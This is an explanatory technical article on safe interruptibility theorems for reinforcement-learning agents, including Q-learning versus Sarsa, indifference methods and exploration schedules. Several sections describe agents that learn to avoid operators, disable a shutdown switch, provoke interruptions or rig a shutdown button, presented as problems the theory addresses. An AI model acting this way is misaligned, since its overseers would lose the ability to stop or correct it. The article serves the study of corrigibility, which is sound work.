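# Safe interruptibility theorems for reinforcement-learning agents

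## Why interrupting a learning agent can change what it learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, under rules its designers set. An agent that is still learning makes mistakes, and if it controls a robot, someone will sometimes want to stop it or take over for a while. These interruptions become part of the experience the agent learns from. If they regularly reduce its reward, the agent may learn to avoid the situations where they happen or, if it can, to disable the switch used to interrupt it. It may also learn to provoke interruptions that increase its reward.

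A safely interruptible agent ends up behaving roughly as if it would never be interrupted again. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford formally defined this property in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, has the property without modification. Sarsa, a close relative that differs from Q-learning by one term in one formula, lacks it but gains it with a small change. Even an idealised agent, built to cope with every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible.

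### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, picks an *action*, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. If the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action, the setting is a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

The agent tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

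r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third of its face value. A constant reward r on every step, forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is ten times r when γ = 0.9.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only need to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state, which is the *greedy* choice. A learning agent has only estimates, which are poor early on. If it always acts greedily and gets some reward from a mediocre action it tries first, it may never discover a better one. The usual remedy is *ε-greedy* choice, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and greedily otherwise.

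Many methods keep a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action, and correct one entry after every step. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives reward r and lands in a new state. The learner moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards a target:

r + γ × (the estimated Q-value of an action in the new state)

Sarsa and Q-learning differ in which next action they use to update their estimates. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. This makes it an *on-policy* method. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it uses the action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes it, and so learns the value of the greedy policy while the agent follows a different one.

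The usual teaching example is a grid with a cliff along one edge. Every step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start, and one move in ten is random. The shortest route runs right along the edge. Q-learning settles on that route because it evaluates the greedy policy, which makes no random moves, but the agent still makes them while learning and sometimes falls. Sarsa settles on a longer path farther from the edge because it evaluates the policy the agent actually follows, including the random moves. Each method is correct about the policy it evaluates. An interruption resembles one of these random moves, except that it comes from outside the agent.

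### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong introduce the problem with a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6 per step, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1 per step. Carrying earns the larger reward because it matters more to the owners. It rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it indoors.

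To put values on these options one has to fix where each action leads. Assume the following, with a delivery counting as a round trip that ends outdoors:

| State | Action | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Sort boxes | Reward 0.6, stays inside | The same |
| Inside | Go outside | Reward 0, moves outside | The same |
| Outside | Carry a box | Reward 1, stays outside | Half the time the same; half the time reward 0 and the robot ends up inside |

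The round trip matters because if every delivery left the robot indoors, it would have to spend a step going out again. The outdoor job would then be worth only about 4.7, and sorting would be worth more in any weather.

With γ = 0.9 and no interruptions, sorting forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Carrying forever is worth 10 to a robot already outside. Going out takes one step that earns no reward, so carrying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to a robot that starts indoors. Since 9 is more than 6, the robot should go out.

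Now add the rain. Suppose the robot goes out once, carries boxes until someone fetches it in, and sorts from then on. Write x for the value of being outside. Half the time the robot earns 1 and is still outside; half the time it earns nothing and is back indoors, where sorting is worth 6:

x = ½(1 + 0.9x) + ½(0 + 0.9 × 6)

This gives x ≈ 5.8, so going out is worth 0.9x, or about 5.2. That is less than 6, so the preference flips and the robot should stay in and sort. Going out again every time it was interrupted would be worse, at about 3.1. Less rain would also be enough to flip the preference. Under the same assumptions, it flips once the operator interrupts about 21% of outdoor steps.

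The robot has correctly learned the task it faced, including the rescues, which its owners did not consider part of the job. The framework stipulates that the reward function contains everything the owners care about, and the trouble of fetching the robot is not in it. This rules out the argument that sorting may be the better use of the robot because someone must run out into the rain half the time.

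This robot can avoid the operator only by staying indoors. If it had another indoor action that used one unrewarded step to disable the shutdown switch permanently, that action would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, more than sorting or going out with the switch intact. The same calculation that kept the robot indoors would then lead it to disable the switch, even without a drive for self-preservation or any reward related to the switch.

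Interruptions can also bias the robot toward being interrupted. If the operator always carried the robot to a spot where it earned more reward than it could on its own, the robot would learn to get itself picked up. Simply deleting the interrupted stretches from the robot's record is not safe either, because that can introduce its own bias.

### What the theorems take for granted

Whether an operator can stop an agent at all is a separate problem from the one in the warehouse. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) remark that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down when someone presses a button. They worry about an agent capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, persuading its programmers not to press it, or building other agents that have no button. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems assume that the interruption mechanism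 works, so when an interruption takes effect, the agent's behaviour changes without a struggle.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. Interruptions are still needed under that assumption, because an agent with the right rewards will still do harmful things before it has finished learning. Getting the rewards right is a separate problem. Orseau and Armstrong cite a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so as never to lose. Safe interruptibility would not help there. Even if someone interrupted the program every time it paused, a safely interruptible learner would still conclude that pausing was best, because interruptions do not change what such an agent finally prefers. An operator who wants the agent to treat an interruption as a penalty has to put that penalty into the reward.

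So the theorems concern one thing only: whether interruptions during learning push the agent towards avoiding them or towards seeking them.

### From compensation to a change of policy

Before 2016, the main idea was to compensate the agent for what it would lose by being interrupted or changed. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, considered an AI system that a person could destroy with a detonator, and adjusted the system's utility function (the score it tries to maximise) so that it valued detonation and survival equally. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied the method to changes of goal. When the goal changes, the method adds the value the agent expected under the old goal to its score and subtracts the value it expects under the new one.

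In the warehouse example, the robot's future reward is worth 10 when it is outdoors and undisturbed. If someone carries it in, it can walk straight out again, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An extra reward of 1.9 at each interruption makes up the difference exactly, so going out is worth 9 again however often it rains. If the extra reward were only 1, the robot would still gain by avoiding the operator, and if it were 3, the robot would gain by attracting the operator's attention.

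Soares, Armstrong and colleagues proved the general version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will sacrifice some reward to prevent the button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly on purpose. The right reward is hard to know when building the agent, and it changes with the agent's prospects. They therefore added a correction that tracks those prospects, and showed that the corrected agent chooses its first action exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief".

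An agent that evaluates each plan as though its shutdown button stays unpressed can have an incentive to rig the button. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

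Orseau and Armstrong did not change the rewards. In their scheme, rather than physically moving the robot, the operator sends a signal that makes it temporarily follow an *interruption policy*, such as "go back inside", instead of its *base policy*, the rule by which it would otherwise choose. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the earlier work on utility indifference was meant to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals, while safe interruptibility is meant to make them indifferent to changes in their policies. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, pointed out that both approaches can be described as corrective rewards, each equal to a difference between two expected values.

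The new description changes what the robot's experience contains. Outdoors, the robot now has an action called "go inside", with reward 0, and the interruption forces that action half the time. The environment is no longer random, because carrying a box always gives a reward of 1 and leaves the robot outside. When interrupted, the robot takes the action "go inside" instead of carrying a box.

Orseau and Armstrong call this a solution to half of the problem, and the warehouse shows why it is only half. For Q-learning, the target for carrying a box uses the best next action, which is to carry another. Given enough experience of every action, the estimate for carrying goes to 10 and the estimate for going out goes to 9, as if it never rained. For Sarsa, the target uses the next action the robot really takes, and half the time that is the forced walk indoors, worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to a robot that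 will then sort. Writing q for the value of carrying a box,

q = 1 + 0.9(½q + ½ × 5.4)

so q is about 6.2. Averaged with the forced walk, being outside is worth about 5.8, and going out is worth about 5.2, the same figure as when the rain belonged to the environment. Sarsa stays indoors.

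## What it means for an agent to be safely interruptible

When interruptions are forced actions, the warehouse robot learns to go outdoors under Q-learning and to stay inside under Sarsa. Judging which outcome is right requires a definition of safe interruptibility that also applies to other operators and environments, including environments where a mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong build their definition from several parts, which are easier to follow separately than in the full statement.

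### Interruptions as a mixture of two policies

An interruption scheme has three components. The *initiation function* I takes the history h, meaning all actions and observations so far, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when the robot's software detects that the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when the operator sends a signal by remote control, and 0 otherwise. The second is the interruption policy, π_INT, which might move the robot back from the cliff. The third, θ, is a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, one per time step, that cap the chance that a requested interruption takes effect. At step t that chance is θₜ × I(h), with a fresh draw at every step.

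One formula, the *interruption operator* (no relation to the human operator), turns any base policy π into an interruptible policy:

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ·I(h))·π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the base policy picks action a after history h. Suppose the robot is outdoors, the operator has pressed the button (I = 1), and θ is 0.9. Under the interruption policy, the robot always goes inside. Under the base policy, it carries a box 95% of the time and goes inside 5% of the time. The interrupted robot therefore goes inside with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 and carries a box with probability 0.095. If θ were 0, the formula would return the base policy.

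The safety mechanism ignores the button one time in ten because an agent that is always interrupted at some spot never finds out what its other actions there would have done. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards it, at a speed that depends on how much exploring the agent still has to do.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later replaced the formula with an arbitrary rule that takes the agent's policy and returns the probabilities of the actions it actually executes. This version also covers a filter that blocks certain actions and a damaged motor that can no longer perform them.

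In this vocabulary, "interruptible" requires very little, because any policy becomes interruptible once a designer applies the formula to it. People who write about AI policy use the word for something much more demanding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. An agent that ignores one request in ten does not meet that definition. Orseau and Armstrong's "safely" adds a condition on what the agent learns, but does not require that its actions be reversible or that the switch be secure.

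### Which policy should the agent learn?

The value V of a policy is the expected discounted reward from following it after a given history. The best policy can be defined in two ways. The *optimal policy* has the highest value after every history, provided its actions always take effect. The *int-optimal policy* is the base policy that has the highest value once the interruption operator has been applied to it.

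Orseau and Armstrong measure learners against the optimal policy, not the int-optimal policy. The int-optimal policy collects the most reward under the conditions the agent really faces, but in the warehouse, an agent following it stays indoors and sorts, or disables the shutdown switch if it can. In *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, a post written while the paper was under review, Armstrong (2016) called interruptibility "safe policy change", meaning that the agent's policy converges to what would be optimal if there were no further interruptions.

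The assumption that the operator will not interrupt again will often be false. The argument for making it anyway is that the interruptions are not part of the job. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who overrides a self-driving car during training to keep it on the road, but who will not be there once the car is in use. A car that learned the int-optimal policy could drive carelessly near the verge, because in its experience someone always corrects the steering.

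The argument also depends on trusting the reward function. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study the opposite case, where the true reward is unknown and an expert's emergency stop is evidence of what it might be. Their agent is meant to learn to avoid interventions, so it gets −1 whenever the expert stops it and 0 otherwise. But in one of their simulations, the expert stepped in whenever a landing craft descended too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether. To prevent this, they keep the new policy close to an earlier one that already contains some information about the task. Orseau and Armstrong's agent has the correct reward from the start, so it does not need to infer the task from interruptions.

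"Never interrupted again" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody will press the button, or that pressing it would have no effect. The coin-betting agent from the work on indifference assumed the first, so it gained by building its button-pressing arm. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit their theorem on effective disbelief to events whose probability the agent cannot affect, which excludes the arm. Orseau and Armstrong's optimal policy corresponds to the second meaning, in which people press the button as often as they really would, but the agent still carries out its own choices. The arm is then useless, because tails pays nothing whether or not the button is pressed, and the bet is worth 5 with or without the arm.

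### Comparing from where the learner stands

An interrupted learner and an uninterrupted optimal agent soon reach different states, so a direct comparison of their rewards would depend partly on how well the learner chooses actions and partly on where the interruptions have left it.

Orseau and Armstrong use the *extension value* to separate the policy that produces the history from the policy being evaluated. The extension value, written V(π, π′) at time t, is what policy π′ would earn if it took over at time t after policy π had acted up to that point.

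Suppose it rains at the warehouse and the operator sends the robot indoors. An optimal robot that nobody had interrupted would still be outdoors, with future reward worth 10, but no policy starting from indoors can get more than 9. The learner would therefore fall 1 short of the uninterrupted robot whatever it did next. When performance is measured along the learner's own history, the target is 9, and the learner reaches it by going straight back outside.

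When mistakes can be permanent, there is hardly any alternative to comparing the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the same history. If a robot wrecks one of its arms in its first week, an optimal agent with a separate history would stay ahead of it forever, so no learner could pass the test. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, informally describes the comparison as one with the optimal policy "were it put in the same situation".

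In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011), whose definitions Orseau and Armstrong borrowed, point out a drawback of this leniency. An agent that enters a "hell" state it cannot leave counts as optimal from then on, because even the best possible policy does no better there. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for learning in such environments. *AIXIjs* recommends treating the criterion with caution for the same reason. Safe interruptibility has a version of this weakness. If the interruption policy itself drives the robot into a canal, every base policy does equally well afterwards, so all of them meet the standard along that history.

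A learner cannot match the optimal policy from its first step, so the comparison concerns what happens in the long run. Writing π* for the optimal policy, the shortfall of a policy π at time t is

V(π, π*) − V(π, π)

Both terms start from the history that π generated. The policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this shortfall goes to zero as t grows, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average shortfall over the first t steps goes to zero. Both definitions require this convergence with probability 1 in every environment of some class fixed in advance.

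Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the difference between strong and weak asymptotic optimality with a two-armed gambling machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Strong optimality requires the agent's chance of pulling the worse arm to shrink to zero, while weak optimality requires only that the proportion of such pulls shrink to zero. Suppose an agent always pulls the better arm except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it tests the other one. It makes 20 tests in its first million steps, and the proportion keeps falling, so it is weakly optimal. But each test lowers the expected reward by 1/3 however late it comes, so the shortfall never settles at zero and the agent is not strongly optimal. Averaging lets an agent explore forever at a decreasing rate, and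 Orseau and Armstrong need it because their idealised agent never stops exploring.

### The definition

In an interrupted agent, the policy that makes the history is the interruptible one, while the policy whose quality matters is the base policy underneath. Orseau and Armstrong call one policy an *asymptotically optimal extension* of another if, along the histories the other one makes, its value approaches the optimum, either strongly or weakly. They can then state the definition of safe interruptibility, which is Definition 6 in their paper:

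A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π_INT, there is a sequence θₜ that tends to 1 such that π is an asymptotically optimal extension of INT(π).

For the strong version, this means that

V(INT(π), π*) − V(INT(π), π) → 0

If an operator interrupts the robot on and off for a million steps and then stops for good, the robot should from then on earn about as much reward as the best possible robot would in its place. The longer it has been learning, the closer it should come to that amount.

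The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters. The operator's side comes first and is unrestricted. The function I may trigger an interruption at every step, and π_INT may be any policy, however bad. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes safely interruptible agents as resilient to "Byzantine" operators, a computer science term for participants who may misbehave in any way.

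The designer then chooses θ, which may depend on I and π_INT but not on which environment in the class is the real one, because the same θ has to work in all of them. If the definition required success for every θ, an agent with anything to learn would generally fail, since with θ = 1 from the first step and a request at every step, the base policy would never choose an action. The definition requires θ to rise to 1 because otherwise the designer could choose θ = 0 forever, which would disable the button and make every ordinary successful learner count as "safely interruptible".

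The definition gives no guarantee for any finite time. An agent can spend its first million steps avoiding the operator and still qualify, as long as the bias eventually fades.

This makes the property awkward to test. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for safety problems, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) instead scored agents by the reward they collected in uninterrupted episodes. They note that this score only imperfectly approximates the 2016 definition. It can fail if the agent knows in advance that an interruption is coming, since nothing it does in that episode will affect its score. They also warn against training an agent on this score, because that can introduce a bias. As the coin example shows, an agent that gains only from uninterrupted episodes has a reason to get its bad episodes interrupted.

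El Mhamdi and colleagues object on different grounds. When several agents learn at once, the best action for each depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimal policy for a learner to approach. They instead put two conditions on the learning process. Every action must still be tried infinitely often in every state despite the interruptions, and the next update, given the current Q-values, state and action, must not depend on θ. This has the advantage that an engineer can check the second condition by reading the update rule. They acknowledge that their alternative is weaker in one respect, because interruptions can still change some Q-values more often than others. If learning could settle on several outcomes, this may bias it towards one of them.

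### The optimal policy qualifies

Orseau and Armstrong's Theorem 7 states that the optimal policy for a known environment is strongly safely interruptible for every I, π_INT and θ.

To prove this, we substitute π* for π in the formula above. Both terms then become the value of the same policy after the same history, so their difference is zero at every step. The proof requires π* to be optimal even after histories that interruptions helped produce. It is, because π* is defined to have the highest value after every history, including those it would never produce on its own.

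No learning happens here, because the class contains only one environment and the agent already has the best policy for it. In his earlier post, Armstrong gave this case a separate name, "μ-interruptibility", where μ is the true environment. The term refers to safe policy change once the agent has worked out which environment it is in, or at least which policy is ideal there.

### The int-optimal policy does not

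Theorem 8 states that the int-optimal policy can fail even the weak version of the definition. To prove it, Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Assume that its transitions are as follows, with action b in s2 returning the agent to s1:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | 1 | s2 |
| s1 | b | 0.9 | s1 |
| s2 | a | 1 | s2 |
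| s2 | b | 0 | s1 |

The operator requests an interruption whenever the agent is in s2, but never in s1. The interruption policy always takes action b.

Without interruptions, taking a forever earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Taking b once in s1 and then a forever is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. So the optimal policy takes a.

Now let every requested interruption take effect. An agent that takes a in s1 gets 1, moves to s2, has to take b there for a reward of 0, and is back where it started two steps later. Its value x in s1 satisfies

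x = 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25x

which gives x ≈ 1.33. An agent that takes b in s1 never leaves, and earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The int-optimal policy therefore takes b.

This can happen even when interruptions are not certain. With a constant θ, always choosing a is worth 4/(2 + θ), which is less than 1.8 when θ exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. Orseau and Armstrong use a rougher bound that is enough for the proof. They count only the first possible interruption, which shows that always choosing a is worth less than 1.75 if θ is at least ½.

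An agent that follows the int-optimal policy thus stays in s1, where nobody interrupts it. At every step, the optimal policy would earn 2 if it took over from s1, while the int-optimal policy would earn 1.8. The shortfall and its average therefore stay at 0.2 and don't go to zero. Choosing a different sequence for θ doesn't help, because any sequence that rises to 1 eventually stays above ½.

An operator would find this failure hard to spot, because the agent does not resist interruption or interfere with the button, and it never seems to need interrupting.

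### The reward a safely interruptible agent gives up

The optimal policy passes the test in this environment by going back into s2 however often the operator sends it away. When interruption in s2 is certain, it earns about 1.33, compared with 1.8 for the int-optimal policy. In the warehouse, the same behavior earns about 3.1 instead of 6.

The loss lasts only as long as the interruptions. When they stop, the value of taking a immediately rises to 2. An agent that had settled on b would stay at 1.8, because it no longer visits the one state where it could detect that the operator has gone. Without discounting, the agent that takes a earns 0.5 per step during the interruptions and 1 per step afterwards, while the agent that takes b earns 0.9 per step throughout. The agent that takes a therefore needs about four undisturbed steps to make up for each step under interruption.

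Safe interruptibility is in some tension with the assumption that the reward function is correct. If the rewards captured everything the owners cared about and the interruptions went on forever, the int-optimal policy would be better by the owners' standard. Safe interruptibility makes most sense when the interruptions will end, as they do when they are limited to training, or when the owners care about keeping the agent within reach and have not put that into the reward. The self-driving car is a clear case of the first kind, but the warehouse is less clear because the rain, and therefore the interruptions, will continue.

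### Training first, or learning while interrupted

Theorem 7 suggests training an ordinary learner without interruptions until it has found the optimal policy, then turning off learning before applying the interruption operator. Interruptions cannot bias the policy because it no longer changes. Orseau and Armstrong note that this works with Sarsa as well as with Q-learning.

Even this easy case relies on the policy being optimal after every history, which a trained neural network does not guarantee. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose control networks keep a running memory of their observations. During an override, that memory keeps updating from manoeuvres the network did not choose. The risk of collision rose after the drones regained control, even though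 the override itself may have been safe. The researchers then tried three network designs that take the interruption into account. The best one reduced collisions after an interruption by 74% relative to the standard network and flew no worse without interruptions. They describe research on safe interruptibility as concerned with interruptions during training, and a guarantee about training would not have covered the problem their drones had.

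A more basic limitation of the recipe is that the operator has to leave the agent alone while it learns. That may be possible in a simulator, but a real robot makes most of its mistakes early in learning, which is when the operator most needs the button. And if the environment keeps changing, the agent never finishes learning, so the operator can never start interrupting it. Orseau and Armstrong are interested in an agent that is still learning and adapting when the operator steps in. They remark that this property could be called "online" safe interruptibility, but they drop the adjective.

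Such an agent learns from the interrupted history, so interruptions can disrupt its learning in two ways. They may be so frequent that the agent never tries some actions often enough to learn their value. Or the agent may try every action often enough and still learn the wrong values, as Sarsa does in the warehouse.

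## How much exploration an interrupted agent still needs

Suppose the warehouse operator calls the robot in every time it steps outside, whatever the weather, and every call takes effect (θ = 1). The robot then never carries a box. The learner updates a table entry only after the robot takes that action, so the entry for carrying keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the outdoor action with the highest estimate is walking back in, at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the estimate for going out is 0.9 × 5.4, or about 4.9. Sorting is worth 6, so staying indoors has the higher estimate, although the true value of going out is 9.

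Q-learning makes this mistake too, because its target for going out relies on the same entry that was never updated. More random moves would not help, because an interruption replaces whatever action the base policy chose, random or not.

In a state where the operator requests an interruption on every visit, an ε-greedy agent with m actions takes any given action with probability at least

(1 − θ) × ε/m

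The request has to fail, the agent has to choose at random, and the random choice has to land on that action. The formula is exact for an action that the interruption policy never takes and that does not currently look best. When θ = 1, the formula gives zero however large ε is, which is why Orseau and Armstrong let some requests fail.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" keeps θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, below 1 at first only because its definition of safe interruptibility covers every possible operator. If the operator interrupts half of the robot's outdoor steps, the robot can still carry boxes on the other half, so θ can be 1 from the start. But if the robot can sense rain, "outside in the rain" becomes a separate state that is interrupted on every visit, so θ has to start below 1 for the robot to explore there.

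Under more general kinds of override, no exploration rule is sure to work, because a filter that always blocks an action leaves it untried whatever the base policy does. Langlois and Everitt note that an ε-greedy policy may fail to explore in their setting, and their convergence theorems assume that the agent tries everything infinitely often.

### The conditions for learning

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) introduced the term GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". A GLIE agent keeps trying every action, but its random moves become so rare that its behaviour approaches the greedy policy. Without interruptions, an agent meets both conditions if it explores with probability ε = c/n, where n is the number of times it has visited the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

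With interruptions, the policy that explores is no longer the policy under evaluation, so Orseau and Armstrong divide the two requirements between them. An interruptible policy is *int-GLIE* if

- the base policy becomes greedy in the limit, and
- the interruptible policy tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Their convergence results also rest on a set of conditions they call Assumption 9:

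- The environment is a finite Markov decision process and is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time.
- Rewards stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.
- For each state and action, the learning rates α add up to infinity.
- For each state and action, the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum.

The learning rate α is the fraction of the way one update moves an estimate towards its target. A common choice is α = 1/n for the n-th update of an entry, which makes the estimate a plain average of all its targets so far. The sum of these rates, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit, while the sum of their squares is about 1.64. If the rates had a finite sum, the updates might be too small in total to correct a bad starting value. If the squares had an infinite sum, as they do with a constant α of 0.1, random variation in the targets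 could keep moving the estimate forever.

The condition that the learning rates sum to infinity already requires exploration. An action's learning rate counts as zero on any step when the agent doesn't take that action, so whatever α is, the sum can be infinite only if the agent takes the action infinitely often. Under Assumption 9, Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal Q-values if the policy is int-GLIE. Orseau and Armstrong's Proposition 11 gives two pairs of ε and θ that make the policy int-GLIE.

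### A schedule based on visits

The first pair depends on n, the number of visits to the current state:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

Both constants are greater than 0 and at most 1. On the n-th visit, the probability of any given action is at least

(1 − θ) × ε/m = cc′/(mn)

Over all visits, these probabilities add up to cc′/m times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which is infinite. The sum grows without limit because ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

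The proof then uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of independent events add up to infinity, then with probability 1 infinitely many of the events happen. If the probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many happen, even if the events are not independent. The infinite case holds because the probability that none of the events after a given point happens is the product of the factors (1 − p), where p is each event's probability. That product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the p's, and this bound is zero when the sum is infinite.

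An agent's choices are not independent, because its action on one visit changes its Q-values and so its later choices. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended lemma, which sums the probability of each event given all earlier events. Here the minimum cc′/(mn) holds whatever happened earlier, so the same product still bounds the chance that the agent never tries the action again.

This shows that the agent tries every action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. We still need to show that it visits every state infinitely often. Consider the set of states that it does visit infinitely often. This set is not empty, because there are infinitely many steps and only finitely many states. Suppose some state were missing from the set. Because the environment is communicating, some action in some state of the set would have a positive chance of leading out of it. The agent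 takes that action infinitely often, so it would land outside the set infinitely often, which contradicts the set's definition. The set therefore contains every state. As n grows in every state, ε falls to 0 and θ rises to 1, which completes the proof.

The guarantee is very weak in practice. With c = c′ = 1, four actions, and an operator who requests an interruption on every visit, about 2,000 requests fail in a million visits to the state. The agent chooses at random in about 14 of those cases, so it tries any given action about 3.6 times in expectation. With the same ε and no interruptions, the expected number of tries would be about 500. To raise the expected number by one, the interrupted agent needs about 55 times as many visits. After any late visit, the total number of visits has to grow sixteenfold before the agent has an even chance of trying the action again.

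These figures apply to an action that currently looks inferior. Once an action has the highest estimated value, the agent takes it almost every time a request fails. A robot that carries one box and receives a high reward will soon get more practice, but one whose early experience of a good action was misleading may wait a very long time to try it again.

The schedule also makes the button least reliable in states the agent has rarely visited. With c′ = 1, a request always fails on the first visit to a state, 71% of the time on the second, 32% on the tenth, and 10% on the hundredth. Setting c′ = 0.01 reduces the failure rate on the first visit to 1%, but the guaranteed number of trials shrinks in the same proportion as c′, from 3.6 in a million visits to 0.036.

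### A schedule based on time

The second pair is the same in every state and depends only on the time step t:

ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t

Here log is the natural logarithm, and both ε and 1 − θ are capped at 1 on the first few steps. The proof for the first pair does not carry over, because the chance of trying an action now depends on the time step of the visit. If visits to some state became so rare that the i-th came at about step eⁱ, the chance of a given action on that visit would be about cc′/(mi²). Those chances have a finite sum, so a proof for this pair has to rule out such long gaps between visits.

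It does so with the *diameter* M of the environment. From any state there is a policy that reaches any other in at most M steps on average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most an even chance of reaching twice its average or more, so that policy arrives within 2M steps about half the time or better. Now divide time into blocks of 2M + 1 steps, and let t be the last step of a block. At each step of the route, the chance that the request fails and the agent picks the right action at random is at least cc′/(m log² t). The agent needs this to happen up to 2M times to get to the state, and once more to take the action it has yet to try there. So in each block the probability of that action in that state is at least

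½ × (cc′/(m log² t))^(2M + 1)

Any fixed power of log t grows more slowly than t, so the bound is larger than 1/t from some point on, and its sum over all blocks is infinite. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent then tries every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong's published bound is larger because it omits the factor 1/m for picking the right action at each step of the route. Including this factor does not affect the conclusion, because for a given environment it only multiplies the bound by a constant.

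It does show how little the proof promises in a large environment. At t = 1,000,000, with four actions and both constants at 1, the expression in brackets is about 1/763, and each extra step of diameter divides the bound by about 580,000:

| Diameter M | Guaranteed chance per block |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10⁹ |
| 2 | about 2 in 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | about 1 in 10⁶¹ |

Exploration is much faster than this in most environments, since the greedy action often leads in a useful direction and the operator does not interrupt everywhere. But in some it really is this slow. One example is a corridor ten steps long, where the operator requests an interruption at every step and the interruption policy sends the robot back to the entrance. At t = 1,000,000, even a robot that always tries to go forward gets through only if ten requests in a row fail, which has a chance of about 4 in 10¹². The first schedule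 works better in the corridor, because θ is still low in states the robot has hardly visited.

The slow rise of θ is also a problem for the operator. About 7% of interruption requests still fail at step 1,000,000 and 3.6% at step 10¹², and the failure rate doesn't reach 1% until about step 10⁴³. If the operator needs just one step of the interruption policy, holding the button down solves most of the problem, because each step is drawn independently and the chance of three failures in a row is about 1 in 2,600. A manoeuvre that needs ten consecutive steps of the interruption policy is harder, because at a 7% failure rate the base policy will disrupt it more than half the time.

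### How fast θ can rise

Orseau and Armstrong ended their paper by asking whether θ could rise faster without losing the convergence guarantees. The proof for the visit-based schedule suggests a way, because it requires only that the product ε(1 − θ), summed over all visits, be infinite. Proposition 11 sets this product to 1/n and splits it equally, so ε and 1 − θ each shrink as 1/√n. A designer who wants more reliable interruption can let ε shrink more slowly, which allows θ to rise faster.

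*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) proves that θ = 1 − c′/n preserves infinite exploration if the base policy never becomes fully greedy, so that every action keeps some fixed chance of being chosen in the limit. With c′ near 1, only about 14 interruption requests fail in a million visits.

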